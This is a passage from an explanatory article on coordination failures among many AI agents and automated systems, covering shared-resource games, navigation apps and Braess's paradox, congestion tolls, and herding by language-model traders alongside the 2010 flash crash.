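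Copies of one model are likely to switch together. Anthropic found similar conformity in tasks with far more options. In one, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, many chose similar projects and ran into similar failures.

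A possible explanation is that training rewards a language model for predicting likely text. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that the resulting agents act like an "average persona", behaving typically but with less variety than real people.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could communicate. This sharply reduced their rewards. Because the agents were so similar, no group of cooperators was left to limit the damage. Their similarity doesn't explain why they defected, though, since identical agents could just as well have kept cooperating.

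### Resources that run out

Unlike an overloaded queue, a lake without fish can't recover once the agents stop. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language-model agents can preserve such a resource in a simulation called GovSim. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently.

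The agents can safely catch half the stock each month, or 10 tons each when the lake is full. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 40 in the first month and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 in the second month and recovers to 40. In the third month, the agents empty the lake. They catch 160 tons in total, whereas keeping to the safe limit would have given them at least 600 over the simulation's 12 months. The other two versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use equivalent mathematics.

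Most of the 15 models never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs, and this fell to 33% when a greedy newcomer joined a group of four. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. A prompt based on "universalisation", which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same, also helped. But *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes that the prompt tells the agents the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Some of the benefit may therefore come from doing the calculation for them.

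Newer models still have trouble sustaining a shared resource, at least when they can't communicate. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim on a 2026 Qwen model without letting the agents talk. With plain step-by-step reasoning, the resource lasted 27% of the 12 rounds on average, or about three rounds. It lasted 47% in the fishing version and 12% in the river version, so the scenario affected the result. Asking agents to predict one another raised the average only to 32%, because an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its own share first. The division-of-labour method that had helped agents share out targets raised the average to 85%.

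Scarcity also matters here, as it did in the bar problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) draw electricity from a shared reserve. Each agent had to keep its own supply running and could not communicate with the others or see what they took. The reserve refilled fastest at a middle level, so draining it too far slowed its recovery. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, they all drained it too far, although they would need it in later rounds.

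Selfishness alone doesn't explain the models' behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would preserve the reserve if each valued the next round at 95% of the current one. The models behaved more like agents who care much less about the future.

Larger groups have a harder time cooperating. Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn them into code, which let them test groups of up to 256. Half of the prompts asked for selfish strategies and half for strategies that served the group. In one game, each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a pot that is doubled and split equally among all players. A contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

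They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher scores. The table shows where total welfare settled, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs half the group to contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a renewable resource | 91% | 15% |

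In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. When groups have four members, some consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their high scores attract imitators, but such groups are very rare with 64 members. Real users may care about things other than their score, or may never compare settings with anyone, so these results are better evidence of which strategies imitation favors than of what users will do.

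### Keeping demand within capacity

Randomised delays are the simplest remedy. If a service rejects 100 agents at once and they all retry exactly a minute later, they overload it again. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, one request arrives every six seconds on average. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a language model set the probability of a request and having ordinary code make the random draw. In their runs, flipping 15% of the final decisions at random kept choices more varied than relying on the model's own randomness.

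Agents can also ask less often, but this leaves some capacity unused. In the example with seven agents and two places, requesting with probability 1/7 instead of 2/7 cuts overloads from 32% of rounds to about 7%, but average demand falls to one place. Self-interested agents have a reason to abandon either version of this remedy, because an agent that shortens its delay or asks more often is likely to be served sooner.

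An enforced quota removes that temptation. In the job queue, a limit on each agent's requests would have made faster polling pointless. The service has to know which user each agent works for, though, since a user who starts ten agents might otherwise get ten quotas. Fixed quotas also waste capacity whenever some users need less than their share.

Agents may fail to set quotas for themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery discussed rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. The rules could punish excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents readily wrote rules that would have saved the group, including expulsions, but voted them down. The test was severe because the lake could not support all five agents in the harshest setting. Agents might be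 more willing to accept a quota that leaves enough for everyone, but an outside authority may have to impose harsher ones.

Prices can ration a resource without anyone deciding how much each user deserves. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies agents under the Kelly mechanism, in which each agent bids an amount to pay and receives a proportional share of the resource. The price per unit is the sum of all bids divided by capacity. If bids for 100 units add up to 50, each unit costs 0.50 and a bid of 10 buys 20 units. If the sum of bids doubles, the same bid buys only 10 units. The job-queue example also divides capacity in proportion to requests, but requests there are free, so nothing stops the agents from sending more. Selfish bidding under the Kelly mechanism still wastes some value, though earlier theory shows that the total value is at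 least three quarters of the best possible.

*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) applies a similar idea to Arthur's problem by letting the bar manage demand with incentives, as a road authority can with tolls. The main drawback of any price is that users with more money get more of the resource, which may be unacceptable for, say, a wireless channel that carries hospital alerts.

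Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on protocols, but expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. The evidence so far is mixed. Talking reduced overuse in GovSim, but it didn't stop Anthropic's agents from defecting together. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Mori and Johnson, 2025) placed 20 agents that could talk in a version of the bar problem, and attendance settled slightly above capacity. A forum works best when the agents only need to agree on who goes when. If each can gain by breaking the agreement, someone also has to enforce it. Competing sellers could use the same forum to fix prices.

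Varied models make agents less likely to move together. Arthur's bar problem required this variation in behavior, which Challet and Zhang's clones lacked. But variety doesn't lower average demand. Suppose seven agents each request a place half the time. With five places, overloads occur in 50% of rounds if the agents always act together and in only 6% if they act independently. With two places, independence raises the overload rate from 50% to 77%, although each overload is smaller on average. A mixed population is therefore most useful once a quota or a price has brought average demand below capacity.

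## Drivers following navigation apps

Navigation apps are the largest case in which software already chooses actions for millions of people. An app answers each request separately, but its users share the same roads. Unlike a full job queue, which rejects requests, a full road slows everyone on it, so each driver slightly delays the others.

### How an app picks a route

An app splits the road network into short segments and estimates how long each will take to drive. Apps work out current speeds from the movements of their users' phones and also use average speeds (*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, 2019). Waze adds drivers' reports of accidents and closures. Google Maps predicts travel times with a neural network, which reduced poor arrival estimates by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney, according to *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion,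 She and colleagues, 2021). The app then typically recommends the route with the shortest predicted time.

An app's travel-time prediction goes wrong if it leaves out the drivers who will act on it. Suppose a side route is five minutes faster than the main road, and each car that joins it slows it by one second. After 300 cars the advantage is gone. If the app has sent 600 cars before it detects the delay from their phones, the side route is five minutes slower, and the app starts sending drivers back to the main road. Shared forecasts caused the same problem in Arthur's bar, but an app with live data can correct itself in minutes instead of a week.

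Apps have also changed which roads drivers consider. Before smartphones, most people kept to motorways and main roads because they knew few alternatives, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). When an app recommends a side street to these drivers, the effect is like building a new road, which can make traffic worse.

### Braess's paradox

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes.

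1. **Two routes.** With 2,000 drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched would be the 2,001st car on the other narrow road and need 65.01 minutes, so nobody switches.
2. **A link opens between A and B that takes no time.** One driver on the A route tries it. This driver takes 20 minutes to reach A and 20.01 from B to End, which saves almost 25 minutes.
3. **The other drivers on the A route follow.** All 4,000 cars now use the road from B to End, which takes 40 minutes. Drivers who use the link need 60 minutes, and those who drive straight to B need 85.
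4. **The drivers on the B route switch too.** Both narrow roads now carry 4,000 cars, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

Nobody gains by going back to either of the old routes, which would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Using the link is the best choice whatever the others do, since a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide one always takes 45. The drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players. They would each save 15 minutes if they all ignored the link, but then any one of them could save 25 by using it.

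*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) lists New York, Boston and Seoul among the cities where researchers have observed the paradox. In Seoul, traffic sped up after the city removed an expressway. This is some evidence of the paradox, but traffic may have sped up because some drivers stopped making the trip.

### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest total that a planner could achieve with the same drivers and roads. In Braess's example, the planner would send 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. Each narrow road would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes. Drivers using the link would need 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of 64.7. The equilibrium average is 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

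Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that when drivers each choose their own fastest route, their total travel time is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. This holds for any road network in which the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of cars. The result also limits Braess's paradox in these networks. A planner could leave a new road unused, so opening one can't raise the lowest possible total, and it can raise the drivers' actual total by at most a third.

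The bound compares selfish driving with the best use of the same roads, so a badly overloaded network can still have a ratio of 1. It also applies to total travel time, not to each driver's. In the example, the 500 drivers the planner sends over the link would take 45 minutes instead of 80, a much larger difference than a third.

The bound fails if delays rise steeply as a road fills up. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, and another takes 60 minutes multiplied by the tenth power of the share of drivers using it. Everyone takes the second road, because it is never slower than the first, and the trip takes 60 minutes. If a tenth of them took the first road, the rest would need only about 21 minutes and the average would fall to about 25. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio of the selfish average to the best possible average has no upper limit in such cases. They also prove that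 selfish drivers spend no more time in total than the planner would need to route twice as many cars.

### What happens as more drivers use apps

Arora et al. (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average. Users whom the app sent on a different route saved 12.5%. Both figures cover only the app's own users in traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, so they are weak evidence about busy roads where most drivers use an app.

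Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, varied the share of app users from 0% to 100% in a simulation of the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from GPS records and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The other drivers took the fastest route as they saw it, with random errors in their estimates. In heavy traffic, going from no app users to all app users had these effects:

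| City | Road segments in use | Share of CO₂ emissions on main roads |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% fewer | rose from 18% to 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% fewer | rose from 10% to 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% fewer | rose from 26% to 34% |

Cornacchia and colleagues measured emissions rather than travel time, but emissions also reflect congestion because they depend on speed and acceleration. In heavy traffic, emissions fell as the first drivers adopted an app. In Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of drivers used an app, depending on the service. When everyone there used Bing Maps, emissions were 9% higher than with no app. In Milan, emissions kept falling up to full adoption of Google Maps or TomTom, for a total reduction of 19% to 22%. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the apps moved traffic in Milan onto main roads with spare capacity, while Rome's main roads were already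 busy.

Using several services together made little difference. Their routes overlapped by 76% on average because they all choose routes by similar criteria. Even TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed the same pattern.

The shift to main roads and the common complaint that apps fill quiet streets can both be true. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes apps sending long-distance traffic through residential areas for time savings that are sometimes negligible, which brings noise, pollution and road damage. Italian cities already restrict traffic in some areas, and the apps take this into account. The simulated drivers without an app also misjudged the time on each segment by a random factor of up to five, so they probably used minor streets more often than real drivers do. Almost any sensible advice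 would move such drivers to main roads.

The simulation used routes based on typical traffic, not live conditions. A live app would steer some drivers away once a jam formed, which might reduce the concentration. Cornacchia and colleagues expect the opposite, because the app's advice also affects the traffic data it uses for later advice. Settling this would require a simulation in which the app responds to the traffic its advice creates.

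### Language models choosing roads

Unlike a standard navigation app, a language-model agent may also reason about what other drivers will do. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) put 18 GPT-4o agents on a small Braess network for 40 rounds. At equilibrium, adding a link to this network raises each driver's travel cost from 300 to 360, because everyone takes the link.

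The number of agents that took the link depended on how they learned about past rounds. When they read a full transcript of everyone's choices and their own payoffs, an average of 4.7 out of 18 took it. When they read a summary of their own choices and how much better they could have done each time, an average of 17.7 took it. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the average was 14.8 out of 18. The summary therefore led the agents to the equilibrium, which in this network is the worse outcome. A navigation app gives drivers similar feedback when it shows that another route would save four minutes.

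Agents can also do worse than any equilibrium. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so an even split took 60 minutes. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react to the same information.

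- With no traffic report, almost every agent switched roads each round, and the average trip took 96 minutes.
- With the previous day's travel times, it took 71.
- With a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, it took 64.
- With the same tip and a warning that many drivers might follow it, it took 95.

The warning made about 96% of the agents avoid the recommended road, so it stayed nearly empty and was recommended again the next day. This pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of a longer test, although an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The average travel time was 95 minutes, 1.58 times the best possible average. Because delays on these roads rise linearly with traffic, that ratio could be at most 4/3 at equilibrium, but these agents were not at equilibrium.

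The lock-in depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering reduced the average time with the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting locked onto one road even without the warning. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 language-model commuters settled into equal travel times on two routes within 20 days, perhaps because their designers had made them reluctant to switch.

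Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with people, in groups of 20 that all received the tip and the warning. Average times in minutes were:

| Agents in the group | People | Agents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | about 96 | about 96 |

Groups made up only of people did well because some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, whereas nearly all the agents avoided it. In mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents left empty. If real agents behaved like this, people who let an agent choose their route would have slower trips than people who chose for themselves.

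### Tolls equal to the delay a driver causes

A toll can make each driver pay for the delay they impose on others. In the planner's solution to Braess's example, each narrow road carries 2,250 cars. One more car slows each of those cars by 0.01 minutes, or 22.5 minutes in total, so the right toll on each narrow road is the value of 22.5 minutes, which is $7.50 for drivers who value an hour at $20.

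Counting the toll as time, each of the old routes now comes to 22.5 + 22.5 + 45 = 90 minutes. The link route uses both narrow roads and comes to 2 × (22.5 + 22.5) = 90 minutes. No driver gains by switching, so the planner's solution is now an equilibrium. If more than 500 drivers used the link, its total would exceed that of the old routes and some drivers would leave it.

But every driver's trip took 80 minutes before the toll, and now the travel time and toll together are equivalent to 90 minutes. Drivers are better off only if they get the revenue back, in cash or in something they value. The revenue is worth 25.3 minutes per driver, so returning it equally would bring the average down to 64.7 minutes.

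New York's toll, which began in January 2025, is much cruder. Most cars pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day, however busy the streets are. The MTA, which runs the toll and the city's public transport, counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering in the first year, a drop of 11%.

In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities. They estimate that the congestion toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11%. The gain fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% afterwards, probably because some drivers came back when they noticed the faster roads.

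Speeds also rose on free roads, where many people had expected the toll to push traffic. They rose by 6.4% on the main roads into the zone and by 1% to 1.5% on highways and arterial roads that few zone-bound drivers use. Cook and colleagues attribute the size of the gains to delays that rise steeply with traffic, so removing a few cars shortens them a lot. The 4/3 bound doesn't apply to such roads, and selfish driving may waste more time on them than in the linear model.

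Simpler measures show a smaller effect. Taxi trips that started or ended in the zone were only 1.4% faster in the first ten months than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *NYC taxis and buses pick up speed with congestion pricing toll*. Taxi speeds had been falling since 2021, so this before-and-after comparison probably understates the effect. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that by October 2026 even fewer vehicles were entering than in the first year, but the city's speed indicator for yellow taxis had fallen while the state's before-and-after figures had risen. The toll has had little effect on air quality so far, according to Cook and colleagues and a city report covered in Spangler's *congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (2026).

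### Advice that spreads drivers out

An app could also recommend routes that are good for traffic as a whole. Simulations reviewed in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) suggest that this could cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, or one to three minutes per traveller.

Google has tried a mild version on real roads. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe a six-month experiment in 10 American cities in *The power of collaboration*. In each city, they chose about 100 congested road segments and made Google Maps treat them as slower than they were, so that it more often suggested alternatives with similar travel times. They switched this on and off citywide on alternating days to measure the effect on all traffic, not just on the diverted drivers.

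The change altered under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by 0.35% on all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. A gain of 0.35% saves only about six seconds on a half-hour trip, but the change took almost no resources and also helped people who didn't use the app. Because the experiment alternated days, it couldn't test whether faster roads would attract more drivers over time, as seems to have happened in New York.

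Larger gains would require some drivers to accept slower trips. In the planner's solution, 3,500 drivers need 67.5 minutes, while those using the link need 45. A driver on the A route who ignores the advice and uses the link saves 22.5 minutes. This costs the other drivers 22.5 minutes in total, but nobody notices because each of the 2,250 cars on the second narrow road is delayed by only 0.6 seconds. If everyone does the same, trips take 80 minutes again. The app could rotate the fast route so that each driver gets it one day in eight, but drivers would still be tempted to use the link on the other seven days, and a rival app could win them over by always offering the fastest route.

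*Investigating the compliance of travelers with the recommendation of socially desirable alternatives* confirms that fewer travellers comply as the sacrifice grows. Explicitly advising them to take a route that relieves congestion worked better than only showing them that a route had lower emissions, though the two versions also offered different benefits. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) proposes learning how often drivers follow advice and making recommendations that account for those who don't.

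Giving drivers different information doesn't require any of them to make a deliberate sacrifice. In groups of 20 GPT agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave five agents the tip and warning and gave the rest the previous day's travel times. The average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agents received the warning and 95 when all did. The best proportion of drivers to warn depends on how each model reacts, so an app would have to find it by experiment.

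### Limits on through traffic

The simplest remedy for Braess's example is to close the link, which cuts everyone's travel time from 80 minutes back to 65. That is only 0.3 minutes longer than the average with ideal tolls, and the authority doesn't need to calculate a toll or return any money. A closure also applies to drivers who would ignore advice, and apps already account for such restrictions when they choose routes.

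It is hard to know which streets to close, because most shortcuts save time overall and closing one of those moves its traffic to roads that may already be full. The closed street becomes quieter, but people living beside the main roads get more noise and pollution. Cornacchia and colleagues note that the neighbourhoods beside main roads are often on the edge of the city. In their simulations, traffic concentrated on main roads even with the existing Italian restrictions. Unlike a permanent closure, a toll that rises with traffic can keep a useful shortcut open at quiet times.

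## Trading programs and herding in financial markets

*Herding* means following what others do instead of acting on one's own information. If many people are buying a share, some of them may know more about the company, so following them can be sensible for each investor. Herding can still lead the whole market to a wrong price.

### How a crowd can ignore what its members know

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a model from 1992. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy into a share offering at a fixed price. The offering is equally likely to be good or bad. Each investor has a private signal, such as their own research, that is right two times in three. Each investor can see what earlier investors did but not their signals.

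1. The first investor buys if their signal is good and declines if it is bad, so everyone can work out what the signal was.
2. Suppose the first investor bought. The second also buys if their own signal is good. If it is bad, the two signals cancel out and the second investor tosses a coin.
3. The third investor sees two purchases. If the offering is good, this happens with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. If it is bad, the probability is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. The odds are therefore 5 to 2 that the offering is good. A bad signal halves these odds to 5 to 4, which still favours buying, so the third investor buys whatever their signal.
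4. The fourth investor knows that the third would have bought anyway and learns nothing from that purchase. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also buys, as does everyone afterwards.

This is an *information cascade*, in which each person does best to ignore their own signal. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two investors make different choices, their signals cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

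The crowd ends up wrong with probability 2/7, or about 29%. An investor acting alone is wrong 33% of the time, so watching thousands of others hardly helps. If 101 investors pooled their signals by majority vote, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But after the first few decisions, investors' signals stop reaching anyone else. This is an externality, because an investor who followed their own signal would inform everyone who came later but gets no reward for doing so.

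A wrong cascade lasts forever if no new information arrives, but a little news can end it. Suppose that after a thousand purchases, a newspaper publishes one bad signal that is as reliable as any investor's own. The odds that the investment is good fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next investor with a bad private signal puts them at 5:8 and doesn't buy. A long run of identical choices can therefore look like strong agreement even though it rests on two people's research.

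### What a moving price changes

The cascade depends on the fixed price. In a stock market, each purchase normally raises the price, which makes following the crowd more expensive.

Suppose a share is worth either 0 or 100, and its price always equals its expected value given the trades so far. It starts at 50, and one purchase raises it to 67. A second trader with a bad signal would value the share at 50 and sell, so a second purchase reveals a good signal and raises the price to 80. A third trader with a bad signal would then value the share at 67, below its price, and sell. Because traders keep following their own signals, each trade adds new information to the price.

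Herding becomes profitable again if the price moves too slowly, which can happen when the *market maker*, who sets the price, doubts that the traders know anything. In one version of the model, there is only a 15% chance of news, and without news all trades are random. The market maker therefore raises the price only from 50 to 58 after two purchases. Traders who have received a signal know that there is news and that the earlier buyers probably had signals too. If signals are right 70% of the time, a trader with a bad signal still values the share at 69, which is above the price, and does best to buy.

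### Language models in a herding experiment

In an experiment published in 2009, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested both versions on 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment at the Federal Reserve with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro each play all 32 traders.

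The traders worked in groups of eight. In every round, each trader saw the price and the past trades, then stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. A computer picked one trader, drew a signal that was right 70% of the time, carried out the trader's choice for that signal and updated the price. Comparing a trader's two answers shows directly whether the signal affects their choice.

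| Share of decisions | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Price adjusts fully** | | |
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 46% | 61% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 29% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| **Price adjusts slowly** | | |
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 20% | 3% |
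| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

Most of the remaining human decisions were not to trade, regardless of the signal. When the models made the same trade regardless of their signal, they always traded against the crowd. They never herded, even though, when the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been most profitable in over a third of their decisions.

The gap in actual herding is smaller than the table suggests, because the professionals also often traded against the crowd. In a revised version, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimate that only about 5% to 6% of the professionals' decisions were herding.

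The models' independence also came largely from a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the share at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one, as if the earlier trades carried no information. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 planned to sell on a bad signal because it valued the share at 30, when the correct value was 83.

This mistake costs the trader money but helps everyone else, because each trade still reveals a signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the same benefit from people who are overconfident in their own judgement. But a bank has no reason to leave a mistake uncorrected if it loses it money. After Hansen and Lee explained in the prompt when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's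 currency. A more capable model might work out when to herd without being told, so the low herding rate may not last.

Some models also behaved differently when Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals. Originally, white meant good and blue meant bad. When red meant good and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 traded against its signal every time, and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. Claude 3.7 was unaffected. A market shock can also change what a familiar indicator means, so good behaviour in ordinary conditions is limited evidence of how a model will behave in a crisis.

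### Making the same trade without watching anyone

Traders can also sell together when none of them pays attention to the others. If they run similar models on similar data, they will often reach the same conclusion at the same time. In one round of Hansen and Lee's experiment, for example, the price was 30, and every Claude 3.5 agent chose not to trade on a bad signal because they had all made the same mistake of valuing the share at exactly 30.

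The experiment gave each trader an independent signal, so agents that followed their own signals would often disagree. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that signals could be more alike in a real market, where thousands of investors might ask the same model to interpret the same central bank announcement. The agents could then all sell at once even though each followed only its own signal.

When funds follow similar selling rules, a small fall in a share's price can become a large one. Suppose bad news lowers the price by 5%, and ten funds own the share. Each fund that sells lowers the price by another percentage point. If every fund sells after a 5% fall, the total fall is 15%. If the funds instead sell after falls of 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, only the first one sells, because the total fall is then 6%, which is too small to trigger the second.

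The distinction matters for remedies. Better public information can break a cascade, because people in it are ignoring what they know, but it may not help traders who all misread the information in the same way. The cause doesn't affect the size of the losses, however. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly argues that herding raises the risk of extreme losses whether or not it is rational for the individual trader.

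### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

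Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market that day. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of this size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

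The crash then developed in several steps:

1. **Fast trading programs bought first.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, accumulated about 3,300 contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so at 2:41 they began selling too.
2. **The selling program sped up.** The fast traders were trading heavily, which raised the volume. If volume doubles from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a 9% rule raises sales from 1,800 to 3,600, even if no new investor wants to buy.
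3. **The fast programs passed contracts among themselves.** In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The official account calls this a "hot-potato" effect.
4. **Buyers ran out.** The value of waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.
5. **The exchange paused trading.** At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

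The selling program kept running until about 2:51. It had sold around 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold more than that during the recovery. The size of the sale alone therefore cannot explain the fall. The speed of selling mattered because too few buyers were ready at that moment.

The fast programs did not have to malfunction for the crash to happen. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined the trades of every account in the E-mini market and found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. They and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb an order to sell 75,000. A limit on holdings protects each firm, but firms with similar limits have to sell at about the same time.

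Individual shares had a separate crisis as the E-mini began to recover. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after sharp price moves. These pauses were sensible for each firm, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. Sell orders were then filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash.

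In this second crisis, the automatic pauses came from similar rules. Some traders then stayed out of the market because prices were falling everywhere and they feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. They were treating other people's trades as information, as investors in a cascade do.

### Evidence on language-model traders

Language models could make trading more correlated even when they price shares well. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that agents in experimental markets tended to price assets near their fundamental value, which should make bubbles less likely. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that the models' answers varied less than people's. These findings are compatible, because traders who all make the correct calculation will also agree. A shared error is dangerous because few traders will be willing to take the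 other side.

Ross and colleagues came closest to measuring that danger when they found a correlation of nearly one half between language models in trading scenarios. Lee, Seo and co-authors, cited by Hansen and Lee, found that language models favour shares in large companies and strategies that trade against the market. If many investors use such models, even a shared preference for trading against the market can lead them to make the same trades.

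*Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Among AI users, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations. The survey does not show whether they followed the recommendations or bought the same shares.

Hansen and Lee summarise the main official warnings. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from major economies, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and market movements more correlated. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee pointed to market concentration as a source of correlated behaviour. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 stability report listed herding among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann add that AI could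 make crises more intense because it reacts to shocks quickly.

These warnings are about what language models could do to real markets, not effects that have been measured. Hansen and Lee note that adoption is at an early stage and that it is hard to tell whether traders are imitating each other or happen to have similar information. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

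### Trading timidly together

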